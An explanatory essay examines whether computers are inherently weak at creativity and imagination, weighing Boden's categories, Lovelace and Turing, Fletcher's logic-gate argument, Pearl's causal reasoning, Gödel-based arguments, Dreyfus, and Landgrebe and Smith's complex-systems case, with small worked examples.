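# Are computers weak at creativity and imagination, and does that give people a lasting advantage over AI?

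## What exactly is claimed, and what do its terms mean?

Many people believe that computers are weak at creativity and imagination. The everyday argument is roughly that a computer is a logic machine and can handle only what reduces to exact rules, that invention and imagination do not reduce to such rules, and that a person who steps outside logic can therefore always beat a computer. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2004) gave "Nothing!" as the popular answer to the question of what creativity and computers have to do with each other.

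The belief that AI is less creative than people is still common. In July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens how AI compares with people (*Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump*, 2026). On questions that require creativity, 37% rated AI worse and 25% rated it better. On questions of factual knowledge, 18% rated it worse and 44% better, and on complex reasoning, 28% rated it worse and 33% better. Respondents who use AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never use it to call it better than humans at all three. That could mean that heavy users know the systems better, or only that enthusiasts use them more. Either way, the poll doesn't show whether the belief is true.

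The belief bundles together three claims that can be true or false separately:

- The impossibility claim: machines cannot create in principle, however good they become.
- The performance claim: present systems create worse than people do.
- The advantage claim: the gap will last, and people can use it against a capable system.

Chess shows how the performance claim can hold without the other two. In 1980 the best chess programs played worse than the best people. But no principle kept machines from playing well, and the human lead did not last. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) counts among the familiar successes of AI. The programs' poor play in 1980 supported the performance claim, but it did not show that people would always win.

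The impossibility claim can also be true on its own. Boden observed that many people would deny that a computer was creative even if it produced theories as ground-breaking as Einstein's or music as highly valued as Beethoven's Ninth. They might be right about what "creative" means and still have no advantage over the computer. A gap could also last forever without being useful. Always writing better sonnets, for example, would do little to help someone outwit a program in a negotiation or a game of Go.

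### Creativity

Psychologists usually call a product creative if it is both new and valuable, where "product" includes ideas and performances as well as objects. This definition excludes a random string of letters, which is new but worthless, and a correct piece of long division, which is useful but not new. Immanuel Kant noted in 1790 that there can be "original nonsense". Some psychologists write "useful", "effective" or "appropriate" instead of "valuable", and Boden also requires the product to be surprising.

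The word "creative" also applies to people and processes, so the choice to look at products needs a reason. *Human Creativity and AI* (2025) credits the psychologist Teresa Amabile with the usual reason, which is that a product is easier to assess objectively than a personality or a process. For example, an experimenter can ask a panel of painters to rate a set of paintings. Silvia Rondini, a cognitive scientist at the University of Barcelona, gave a similar reason in an interview with Nautilus, but added that the definition is "still under discussion" because critics think it neglects the process and the individual.

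Part of the dispute is over whether something must be valuable to be creative. An ingenious new torture device seems creative, though there is nothing good about it. The philosopher Berys Gaut replies that a creative thing need only be good of its kind, in this case good as a method of torture. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird argue that a device so badly judged that it kills its victims at once fails even as torture, but may still be creative. This disagreement matters little for comparing people with machines, because the same standard applies to the work of both whichever side is right.

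According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers widely agree that creativity requires some special process, but they do not agree on which. Gaut imagines someone who knocks over a set of paints while walking through a studio, and the paints spill onto a canvas and happen to make a beautiful and original painting. The result is new and valuable, but Gaut denies that the person was creative, because it was luck. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) calls the requirement behind this verdict the Intentional Agency Condition, which says that creators must act on goals they consciously represent and desire. Its defenders add that "creative" is a word of praise, and that people deserve praise only for what they are responsible for. Other philosophers require that the maker did not copy the idea, or did not fully foresee the result.

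Amabile replies that judges should not need to know where a product came from. In a preprint still awaiting peer review, Pearson and colleagues want to drop the Intentional Agency Condition but still agree with Gaut that the paint spill is not creative. Their reason is that the spill was a fluke, which nobody could expect the clumsy visitor to repeat. They argue that creativity requires an ability, meaning an inner organisation that can produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not at random. A stated intention is good evidence of such an ability, but so is repeated performance, which a machine without consciousness could supply.

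They also point to the rising frequency of the phrase "creative AI" in books and news up to 2022. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence, because people also use the phrase when denying that creative AI exists. The account does explain the spilled paint, but it will not satisfy a critic who thinks that art expresses human experience, because producing output reliably does not give a machine any experience to express.

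*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) calls the two standards functionalist and ontological creativity. Functionalist creativity concerns the observable properties of the product. Ontological creativity concerns the process behind it and the maker's motives and place in a society. A seashell can meet the functionalist standard by being new, valuable and surprising, although no agent made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes nearly the same distinction between "weak" artificial creativity, where a computer behaves as if it were creative, and "strong" artificial creativity, where it really is creative.

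Much of the argument over the impossibility claim depends on which definition of creativity one adopts. If creativity requires conscious intention, and no machine can be conscious, then no machine can be creative, whatever it produces. The performance and advantage claims depend far less on the definition, because a player can lose to a new and effective move whether or not anything intended it. "New and valuable" is therefore the definition to use for those two claims.

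### Boden's distinctions

Boden sorts creativity by how the new idea comes about. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as the physicist Niels Bohr did when he compared the atom to the solar system. The ideas need some intelligible link. Boden compares combining ideas without one to shaking marbles in a bag.

Exploratory creativity is searching within a set of rules, which Boden calls a conceptual space. Sonnets, chess and tonal music are such spaces. Her example is Charles Dickens, who described Scrooge as "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner". English grammar already let writers put any number of adjectives before a noun, and Dickens used more than readers expected.

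Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. Arnold Schoenberg dropped the rule that a piece of music must begin and end in the same key, and so arrived at atonal music, which the old rules had excluded.

The border between exploring and transforming is less clear than these examples suggest. Schoenberg changed the rules of tonal music, but he can also be said to have explored a region of what a piano can play that composers had left alone. This matters because some critics grant machines combinational and exploratory creativity but not transformational creativity. Franceschelli and Musolesi take this position, though they concede that how to test for transformational creativity is an open problem and may be unsolvable.

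Boden also distinguishes between what is new to its maker and what is new in history. She imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare made the comparison first, but the girl's remark is still creative because she came up with it herself. Isaac Newton's calculus was likewise creative whether or not Gottfried Leibniz had it before him. Anything new in history must also be new to its maker, but the reverse is not true.

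This difference is hard to apply to a machine. A program trained on a large part of the web has very likely processed *Macbeth*, so a tester must rule out the possibility that an image that seems new was stored during training. Requiring historical novelty would avoid the problem, but most people seldom meet that standard.

### Imagination and divergent thinking

Imagination overlaps with creativity but differs from it. Someone who pictures her own kitchen is imagining without creating anything. The word "imagination" also has two senses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with someone who imagines that King's College is on fire. She may be forming a mental image of the flames, or she may be treating the fire as a fictional "what if" without believing in it, and often she does both.

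Mental images need not be visual. Nanay (2026), in *Mental Imagery*, begins with the example of visualising an apple with closed eyes and extends the notion to all the senses, so a tune running through one's head would count. "What if" thinking is possible without mental images of any kind. A driver can work out what to do if a bridge is closed without picturing the bridge. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the Victorian scientist Francis Galton found people who could form no mental images, including leading scientists. Those scientists could hardly have done their work without "what if" thinking.

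Imagination can mean having something like mental pictures, or it can mean taking up an unreal situation and working out what would follow. A machine's outputs cannot settle whether it has mental pictures, because that is a question about experience, but a tester can check whether it draws the right consequences from an unreal situation. The philosopher Marta Halina has argued that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, comes close to imagination when it plays out possible continuations before choosing a move. This is imagination in the second, "what if" sense, and it doesn't imply that AlphaGo has mental pictures.

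Divergent thinking means producing many varied answers to an open question, such as listing uses for a brick, rather than finding one right answer. Psychologists have built widely used tests on it, but Rondini told Nautilus that originality makes up only a small part of the usual scores. Divergent thinking is at most one ingredient of creativity, which also requires recognizing which answers are good.

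### Formal computation, language models and image generators

Formal computation means changing symbols step by step according to exact rules, as every digital computer does. Three lines are enough for a complete example:

1. Start with the letter A.
2. At each step, replace every A with AB and every B with A.
3. Stop after four steps.

The result is A, then AB, ABA, ABAAB and ABAABABA. Anyone can follow the rules without knowing whether the letters stand for long and short drumbeats or for nothing. The lengths are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and from the third onwards each is the sum of the two before it, although no rule involves addition. People who hold the everyday belief are right that all a computer's work is of this kind. They also infer that the products must be mechanical or predictable in some way that rules out creativity, and that inference needs its own argument.

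A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers take a very large amount of text, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust billions of numbers inside the program so that it gives a high probability to the token that comes next. Franceschelli and Musolesi write the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it: p(x₁ … x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁ … x_{T−1}). To write, the program draws a token according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less random. Developers usually train the model further by rewarding answers that people rate highly or that turn out to be correct. An "agent" is a program that runs such a model in a loop and lets it use tools, such as a search engine, whose results become part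 of its next input. Most image generators, like language models, consist entirely of formal computation, but they use a different method called diffusion. Developers add random noise to pictures and train a network to remove it. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided at each step by a written description.

### What counts as evidence for each claim

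The evidence for and against the impossibility claim is mainly argument about what computation is and what creativity requires. The classic statement of the claim is Ada Lovelace's remark in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computing engine had no power to originate anything. A bad poem from a current model does not support the claim, because later models might do better, as chess programs have since 1980. Under the product definition, one clear counterexample refutes the claim: a machine output that is new and valuable, was absent from the training data, and did not get its central idea from the user. Under a definition that requires conscious intention, outputs are not evidence either way, so the argument has to be about consciousness.

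Testing the performance claim requires comparisons in which people and models do the same task and judges don't know whose work they are rating. A model that beats a sample of students may not beat professional artists, and if its prompt included a person's idea, the result doesn't show what the model can do unaided. The model's age matters most, because studies published in 2026 often tested models from 2023 or 2024, and their findings support conclusions only about models from that period.

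No single comparison can establish that people have a lasting advantage over AI, however large the gap it finds. When Nautilus asked Rondini whether models would never reach human levels of creativity on their own, she limited her answer to "the kinds of models that we have right now" and said later success was possible. Evidence for a lasting advantage would need to include a record of how the gap has changed from one generation of systems to the next, and some reason to think that improvement will stop before closing it. It would also need to include contests in which a person beat a strong system by doing something new to it. Rematches are more informative than first wins, because developers can train a system on the trick that defeated it.

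## Does a machine built from logic gates have to think in logic?

In her notes on Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that he never finished, Ada Lovelace wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could "do whatever we know how to order it to perform". That was fair to the Engine, because its users would have had to spell out every operation in advance. Many people have since applied her remark to all computers, and in 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing answered it in an article on whether machines can think.

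### Turing's two replies

Turing first recast Lovelace's remark as the claim that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. Delacroix (2021) reports in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality* that he answered that machines surprised him all the time. He would do a calculation in a hurry, make a mistake, and then not expect the machine's result. In a BBC broadcast the following year he went further, saying that if a program led a machine to do "something interesting which we had not anticipated", he was inclined to say that the machine had originated it.

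Turing's other reply, near the end of the 1950 article, was that machines could learn. In *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, Abramson (2008) argues that Turing's interest in learning machines is best understood as an answer to Lovelace. The programmer of such a machine writes a learning procedure without knowing what the machine will learn. Language models fit this description because their developers write the training procedure but do not choose the billions of numbers it produces.

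Delacroix objects that surprise and originality only sometimes coincide. An artist may break with every accepted norm and surprise nobody, because nobody is paying attention. A performer may exactly follow instructions designed to startle an audience. A mother often can't predict what her toddler will do next, but doesn't call the child original for that reason. Turing's own surprises came from the limits of his arithmetic, and Delacroix calls such surprises trivial. She contrasts them with encounters that make people question how they understand themselves or the world.

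This refutes the reply from surprise but weakens the reply from learning less. Delacroix grants that learning machines have "operational" autonomy, like a pupil who has mastered long division, but denies them the "creative" autonomy to question and change the rules they were given. She also says that nobody has originated anything unless the work has a future, meaning that other people take it up and a new practice grows from it. She concludes that Lovelace was right, because the machines of 2021 lacked the capacity for interpretation that an effort to be original draws on. That conclusion is mostly about the maker's needs and motives, so it bears on ontological creativity. The product definition requires no motive, and a machine's proof or melody could have a future in Delacroix's sense if mathematicians or musicians built on it.

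### Fletcher's argument from logic gates

Lovelace did not explain what it is about computers that would stop them from originating anything. Angus Fletcher, a professor of story science at Ohio State University who also worked in a neurophysiology laboratory, has proposed an explanation. He published it as a "logical proof" in the journal *Narrative* in January 2021, and then for general readers in Nautilus' *Why Computers Will Never Write Good Novels*. He begins with the history of the computer. In 1854 George Boole turned Aristotle's logic into an algebra of ones and zeros, and in 1937 Claude Shannon saw that electrical switches could carry out that algebra. A logic gate is a small circuit that does one such operation. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. The argument then runs as follows:

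1. A computer does its thinking in a part of the processor called the arithmetic logic unit, which can run only AND, OR and NOT.
2. Logic of this kind yields equations of the form A = Z, which mean the same read backwards, just as 2 + 2 = 4 means the same as 4 = 2 + 2.
3. Causes run one way. If A causes Z, it does not follow that Z causes A.
4. Stories, plans and inventions are chains of causes and effects.
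5. Therefore no computer can plan, imagine or write fiction.

Fletcher says brains don't have this limit because neurons pass signals in only one direction. When neuron A connects to neuron Z, they form a one-way circuit, which he equates with the thought that A causes Z.

His argument rests on claims about how circuits work, not on a soul, free will or consciousness, so it is easier to test than most versions of the impossibility claim. In the Nautilus essay he describes brains as machines made of different parts, and he allows that some future technology other than the computer might run narrative. He concluded in 2021 that computers could not write even the clumsiest fairy tale, and that the best they could do was "word soups".

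In later versions of the argument, Fletcher concedes more about what AI can produce but still holds that logic limits it. In *Narrative Creativity*, Fletcher and Benveniste (2025) accept that logic combined with randomness lets AI generate new word patterns and blends of images, some of them useful. They still hold that logic can compute correlations but cannot discover how causes work, and that narrative creativity will always be "mechanically impossible" for computers. Fletcher spoke of AI's "permanent incompetence" in *Ohio State's Angus Fletcher*, an Ohio State Alumni Magazine interview about his book *Primal Intelligence*. He said that "there's a hardware limit to logic gates", which would remain even if AI acquired models of the world or moved to quantum computers. He added that computers can think only in probabilities, which come from past data, while people can think in possibilities,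 meaning actions that nobody has tried.

### Do gates only state equations?

The claim that processors run on AND, OR and NOT is nearly true. Engineers can build a whole processor from one type of gate if they also feed the output of some gates back into their inputs. That feedback gives the computer memory, because the circuit keeps a value after the signal that set it has gone. With memory, a machine's next step can depend on what happened before.

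Some of what a machine built from logic gates does works in only one direction. Many programs contain the instruction x = x + 1, which would be false for every number if it were an equation. The instruction means "take the number stored under x, add one, and store the result in its place". If x was 4, it becomes 5, and running the instruction again gives 6, not 4. Even a single AND gate does not run backwards, because an output of 0 could have come from any of three different pairs of inputs. Logic on paper also has one-way statements, such as "all dogs are animals", which does not mean that all animals are dogs.

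Fletcher anticipates part of this. He agrees that the physical computer exists in time and is full of causes and effects, but says that the procedures it runs belong to a "timeless mathematical present". The instruction x = x + 1 is a counterexample to that too, because the difference between the old and new values of x is part of the procedure, and a programmer who ignored it would get the wrong answer.

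He is more convincing when he says that a one-way rule is not in itself a cause. His example is "If Bob bought this toothpaste, then he will buy that toothbrush." The rule may predict Bob's behaviour well, but he buys both because he wants clean teeth. The same point counts equally against his account of the brain. A one-way signal from neuron A to neuron Z shows that activity in A affects activity in Z, but not that the brain treats what A represents as the cause of what Z represents. The reader of a detective novel usually learns about the death in the first chapter and the poisoning near the end, yet she still understands that the poisoning caused the death.

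Nobody yet knows how brains represent a plot. William Benzon, a scholar who had been writing about computing and literature since the 1970s, read Fletcher's article and the published exchange that followed, and sided with neither Fletcher nor his critics. He wrote in *Can computers do narrative?* (Benzon, 2022) that "we are far from understanding narrative" at the level of neurons or of computation. He had a reason to distrust confident forecasts in either direction. In 1976 he and David Hays had imagined a program, Prospero, that could read a Shakespeare play in some interesting sense. Benzon privately expected it within about twenty years, but it did not arrive.

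### What the parts do and what the whole represents

Even if gates could only state equations, Fletcher's conclusion would still depend on the premise that a machine can represent only those relations that hold among its smallest parts. Nothing supports that premise in general. A newspaper photograph can show a face even though none of its ink dots looks like a nose, and a flat map can show which of two hills is higher.

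Fletcher himself rejects the premise in the case of probability. In the Nautilus essay he considers the old worry that computers must think in black and white because their switches are either on or off, while neurons can fire to different degrees. He calls this difference basically irrelevant, because Bayesian statistics and other mathematical techniques let computers handle shades of grey. On this view, two-state switches can represent "three quarters likely". He doesn't explain why they could represent degrees of likelihood but not the direction of a cause.

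A very small program can represent the direction of a cause. It describes a lawn that gets wet if it rains or if the sprinkler is on, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

1. rain = 0
2. sprinkler = 0
3. wet = rain OR sprinkler

To act on this little world, someone replaces one line with a value of her own choosing and runs the program again.

| What she does | rain | sprinkler | wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
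| Sets rain to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sets wet to 1, as if with a bucket of water | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Making it rain wets the grass, but wetting the grass does not make it rain. If the third line were an equation that always had to hold, the bottom row of the table would be impossible, since wet grass would require either rain or the sprinkler. The program allows it because pouring the water replaces the third line and leaves the other two alone. This also lets the program distinguish changing something from observing it. Someone who finds the grass wet, and knows that nobody has interfered, can conclude that it rained or that the sprinkler was on, while someone who wet the grass herself can't conclude anything about the weather from it.

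The same program can answer a question about what would have happened. Suppose that it rained yesterday, the sprinkler was off and the grass got wet. Would the grass have been wet without the rain? The computer keeps the sprinkler at 0, changes rain to 0 and runs the third line again, and the answer is no. If the sprinkler had been on as well, the answer would have been yes. This is a very modest form of "what if" imagination, and the only logical operation it uses is OR.

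Fletcher claims that AND, OR and NOT cannot run sequences of cause and effect at all, but in this program they do. A defender of Fletcher could repeat Lovelace's point and say that the programmer knew which way the causes ran and the computer just followed instructions. That is true, and it is a good reason not to credit the program with discovering anything, but it doesn't support Fletcher's claim about what AND, OR and NOT can run.

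The program is also evidence against his contrast between possibilities and probabilities. It contains no past data or probabilities, yet it works out the result of an action that nobody has taken. Language models do use probabilities, but they can assign one to a sentence that nobody has ever written, because they calculate it one token at a time. Past data shape these probabilities and may well make a model's ideas conventional, but they do not limit the model to repeating what has already happened.

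If gates can run a program that represents causes, the hardware doesn't impose the limit Fletcher describes. Any limit would have to come from the programs, what they learn from, or how much computing they need. Fletcher also extends his limit to quantum computers, but that claim needs a separate argument because their gates perform different operations from the ones Boole described.

### What Pearl's work shows about machines and causes

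Fletcher cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl as his main authority. Pearl developed Bayesian networks, diagrams that record how the probability of one event depends on others, and later developed a mathematical theory of causes. In the Nautilus essay, Fletcher refers to "Judea Pearl's proof that the computer ALU cannot perform causal reasoning" (the ALU is the arithmetic logic unit). Fletcher also says that Pearl's "causal calculus", a set of rules for reasoning about causes, works but can never run on a computer, because some of its core functions require a human brain.

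Pearl's best-known warning concerns data and not circuits. As the essay *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* summarises it, statistics and probabilities are not enough for understanding causes, and one needs a causal model as well. Fletcher's toothpaste example can show why. Imagine that a shop records 200 customers and asks each of them whether they care about having clean teeth. The table gives the number who bought a toothbrush in each group:

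| | Bought toothpaste | Did not buy toothpaste |
|---|---|---|
| Care about clean teeth | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 |
| Do not care | 5 of 20 | 20 of 80 |
| All customers | 65 of 100 | 35 of 100 |

An analyst who sees only the bottom row knows that toothpaste buyers are much more likely to buy a toothbrush. Buying toothpaste might lead people to buy a brush, or the wish for clean teeth might lead them to buy both. Each explanation can produce exactly the same bottom row, so the analyst can't tell from that row alone which one is right. An experiment in which the shop gave toothpaste to randomly chosen customers could settle the matter, because the two explanations imply different results. Any person or computer with only the bottom row faces the same limit.

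Now suppose the analyst has the whole table and assumes that caring about clean teeth influences both purchases and that nothing else does. Pearl's theory then tells her how to predict the effect of the giveaway without running it. She takes the rate of brush-buying among toothpaste buyers in each group and weights it by the size of that group in the whole population. Pearl writes "do" for an action, as opposed to an observation:

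P(brush | do(toothpaste)) = 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.5

The same sum for customers without toothpaste also gives 0.5, so toothpaste has no effect, and the gap between 65 and 35 came entirely from who chose to buy it. The general calculus has three rules for turning expressions about actions into expressions about observations. Each rule applies only when the arrows in a diagram of causes meet a certain condition, which a program can check by following the arrows. Free software such as DoWhy does this kind of analysis on ordinary computers.

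A claim close to Fletcher's is reasonable. Somebody has to supply the assumption about what influences what, and in practice that is usually a person who knows the subject. But this describes how analysts divide the work now, and doesn't show that a machine could never supply the assumption.

Pearl does not appear to think he has proved that machines can't reason about causes. A news article on *The Book of Why* (2018), which he wrote with Dana Mackenzie, reports that he wants machines to reason about causes instead of associations, and that he expects a machine with a causal framework to be able to ask "what if" questions. The book also describes a "mini-Turing test", in which a machine hears a simple story and answers questions about its causes. Pearl has spent 25 years on this task, and the philosopher Tiehen, in *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, quotes him as saying that "passing the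 mini-test has been my life's work".

### Can a language model learn causes from text?

None of this shows that language models reason well about causes. The lawn program has its causes written into it, whereas a language model has to learn what it knows by predicting text. It might form something like a working model of how events cause one another, or it might only learn which words tend to follow "because".

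Pearl's warning about data does not settle the question, because text, unlike a table of purchases, includes reports of experiments, repair manuals, and explicit statements that one thing caused another. A model can therefore learn about causes secondhand, as most people learn that smoking causes cancer. But text also contains superstition, and a program that has read many explanations may still make mistakes when it has to produce its own. An agent can sometimes test a cause directly by changing one line of a program, running it and seeing what happens.

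Tiehen expects language models to pass the mini-Turing test eventually, but he thinks this is a fault in the test, because they could pass without any grasp of interventions or counterfactuals. In one of Pearl's stories, a court orders an execution, the captain of a firing squad gives the signal, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. Asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire, a model should answer no, because the second man's bullet would have killed him. A model could get this right because the story and its answer are in its training data.

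A tester can reduce the problem by changing the story so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. In a version where the second man's rifle is jammed, for example, the prisoner would have lived. A model that has stored the standard answer will fail this version, while one that follows the causes should pass it and many others, including stories about invented machines that no text describes. Success on a wide range of such cases would be good evidence that a model can use causal relations. Right answers are enough for the performance claim, though they would not satisfy someone who thinks real understanding requires something more.

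Literary scholars have disagreed less about this than the titles of their papers suggest. "What the Rise of AI Means for Narrative Studies" (Chun and Elkins, 2022), the first published reply to Fletcher, argued that AI would certainly have a role in the field and that only the timing was in question. It cited AI's record of breakthroughs and claimed that the old cycle of enthusiasm and "winters", when progress and funding dried up, had ended. A record of progress is weaker evidence against Fletcher's argument than a fault in his premises would be, since a field can advance for decades and still meet a limit. Fletcher replied in the same issue with "Why Computer AI Will Never Do What We Imagine It Can".

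Four years later, one of the two critics, Elkins, observed in *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?* (2026) that models struggle to write fiction, even though developers train them on enormous amounts of modern fiction and want more of it. Part of her explanation is that fiction depends on "narrative causation", a logic of plot in which events must surprise the reader and meet other demands that ordinary cause and effect does not make. This theory does not measure how well models reason, and weak plots could have other causes, such as training that rewards safe and agreeable answers. It also gives less support than Fletcher's theory to the claim of a lasting human advantage, because Elkins attributes the difficulty to the current architectures of the networks, which developers can change without giving up logic gates.

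## Are there problems people can handle that no computation can?

Fletcher blamed logic gates for the limits of computers. Other critics blame computation itself, which would mean that no change of hardware or training could help. Their arguments draw on mathematical logic, how skilled people act, and the science of complex systems such as brains and the weather.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

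A formal system consists of starting assumptions, called axioms, and exact rules for deriving further sentences from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its denial. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system rich enough for simple arithmetic has a true sentence it cannot prove.

Call the system F. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence of arithmetic, G, that amounts to the statement that F has no proof of G. If F did have a proof of G, it would also prove that such a proof exists, because F contains enough arithmetic to check any proof. F would then prove both G and its negation, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore has no proof of G, which means G is true.

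In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used this theorem to argue that minds are not machines. He held that it is "of the essence of being a machine" to embody a formal system, as *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes him. His argument runs as follows:

1. Any machine that does mathematics embodies some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and rich enough for arithmetic, the machine cannot prove F's sentence G.
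3. A person can see that G is true.
4. So the person is not that machine, and the same reasoning applies to every other machine.

The usual objection is to the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that much itself. To conclude that G is true, which F can't do, a person has to know that F is consistent. Mathematicians have good reasons to think that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but Lucas's argument needs more than that. If a person were a machine, the relevant F would be the system that describes all her own mathematical thinking, and she has no way to establish that it is consistent. Even experts can be wrong about the consistency of systems they designed themselves. In 1902 Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, learned from Bertrand Russell that his own foundation for arithmetic was inconsistent. The philosopher Jonathan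 Simon also calls the third step "problematic" (Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*).

Lucas replied that people are fallible but not inconsistent, because they give up a belief when they find a contradiction. A program can do that too, and removing the contradictions it finds does not show that none are left. The physicist Roger Penrose defended the argument differently in *Shadows of the Mind*. According to *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), he held that mathematicians really are doing what they think they are doing, so their procedures "ought all to be knowable". But a mathematician can check every line of a proof without knowing how she thought of it, so her brain could be running a procedure that she has never seen and could not vouch for.

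Turing had already given another answer, that the argument assumes a machine that makes no errors, which intelligence does not require. *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009) repeats this answer. A computer running a language model follows its instructions exactly, but the sentences it prints are not theorems of a consistent system, and some contradict each other. Such a program could print G and be right, as a person might be, without contradicting Gödel's theorem.

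Even a sound version of the argument would give people little practical advantage. The sentence G for a large program would be far too long for anyone to read, and a second program with "F is consistent" as an extra axiom could prove G immediately. Simon adds that dealing with the everyday world might still need only computational abilities.

### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, began criticising AI in the 1960s, when many researchers tried to produce intelligence by writing facts and rules into programs. His argument was roughly this:

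1. Computers act on explicit facts and rules.
2. Skilled people mostly do not. A good driver sees that a ball rolling into the road matters and that the colour of the parked cars does not, and she consults no rule to see it.
3. Rules cannot replace this skill. A rule about what is relevant holds only in some situations, recognising those situations takes another rule, and so on without end.
4. So computers cannot do what skilled people do.

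Simon summarises this as the view that computers may know *that* something is the case but will never know *how* to do things. AI researchers had met a similar difficulty, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. Someone who moves a cup of tea to another table knows that the tea has moved too and that the walls are still the same colour. A program that works from written facts needs a way to tell which facts the move has changed without checking them all.

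The main objection is that Dreyfus was attacking hand-written rules, while many later systems learn from examples. A network that learns to drive still follows rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not rules about balls or parked cars. Training adjusts the numbers so that whatever helps the network give the right answer has more influence on its output. Nobody has to write down what is relevant, so the endless series of rules in the third step never starts. Neurons also behave in regular ways, but Dreyfus did not conclude from this that drivers consult rules.

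In the 1992 edition of his book, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus doubted that learning networks would generalise from examples as people do, because he thought this depended on having a human body and human needs. His worry was reasonable. A network that has seen cows only in green fields may learn to respond to the grass, and then miss a cow on a beach. But this concerns how well a machine learns, which researchers can test on each new system, and it no longer shows that computation rules out skill.

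### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe is a scientist who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argued that a machine with general human intelligence is mathematically impossible. The second edition (2025) keeps the same core argument. They are materialists, so their case does not depend on a soul. In outline, it is:

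1. The human brain is a complex system, and people live among other complex systems, such as societies and the weather.
2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, and not well enough to predict their behaviour reliably.
3. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which would take a model that predicts their behaviour.
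5. So no machine can match human intelligence.

"Complex" does not mean complicated here. An airliner is complicated, but engineers can predict what it will do. Landgrebe and Smith give seven marks of a complex system:

- Its parts and their roles change over time.
- Its parts interact in different ways depending on what kind of part they are.
- Several basic physical forces act in it together.
- It is non-ergodic, which means roughly that averages do not reveal what a single case will do.
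- A supply of energy from outside keeps it from settling down.
- Its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting, and its behaviour depends on the context.
- It is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can become large ones later.

In a later essay, *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) rely most on the mark of non-ergodicity, which they explain with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's money grows by half or shrinks by 40%, with equal chances. Suppose four people start with £100 each and play two rounds, and each gets a different one of the four equally likely sequences of wins and losses. They finish with £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average has risen to £110.25, or 5% a round, but three of the four have lost money. A win and a loss together multiply a player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over many rounds almost everyone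 heads towards nothing while a few become very rich. A player who knew only the average would badly misjudge what was likely to happen to her.

The authors say this simple example does not carry over to real complex systems. The example also shows that a non-ergodic process can be easy to model, since a line of arithmetic gives both the average and the usual result. The obstacle to modeling brains and societies would have to come from how irregular they are, not from non-ergodicity alone.

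They then apply the idea to machine learning. Developers train a model f by reducing its average error on n examples:

(1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here f(x₁) is the model's answer to the first example, y₁ is the correct answer, and "loss" measures how far apart they are. A low average loss guarantees good results on new cases only if those cases come from the same distribution as the examples. A mismatch is called distribution shift, and Landgrebe and Smith think that human life always produces it. The AI researcher Walid Saba gives self-driving cars as an example in a 2022 review of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Once many are in use, they change how traffic behaves, so data from before their arrival cannot fully describe the roads they will drive on.

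Distribution shift does remove the guarantee, but a model may do well without one, as people often do when they move to a foreign country. Landgrebe and Smith go further and predict that machines will fail on any sequence of tokens that their training data did not contain. Taken literally, this is false, because most long sentences are new and language models routinely continue them sensibly. The prediction may hold for situations that are new in some deeper way. To support the impossibility claim, Landgrebe and Smith would have to specify that kind of novelty and show that no program could handle it.

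### Do people cope any better?

Simon assumes, for the sake of argument, that there are complex systems that nobody can model well enough to predict. He then asks how people cope in a world full of such systems, and distinguishes two meanings of "cope".

People don't cope with things like the weather and the stock market as well as someone with good predictive models would. They can't say whether it will rain on their street at three o'clock a month from now, and most investors fail to beat the market. People cope only in the sense that they get by with rules of thumb, such as packing both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Computers might cope in the same way, because a program can follow rules of thumb too.

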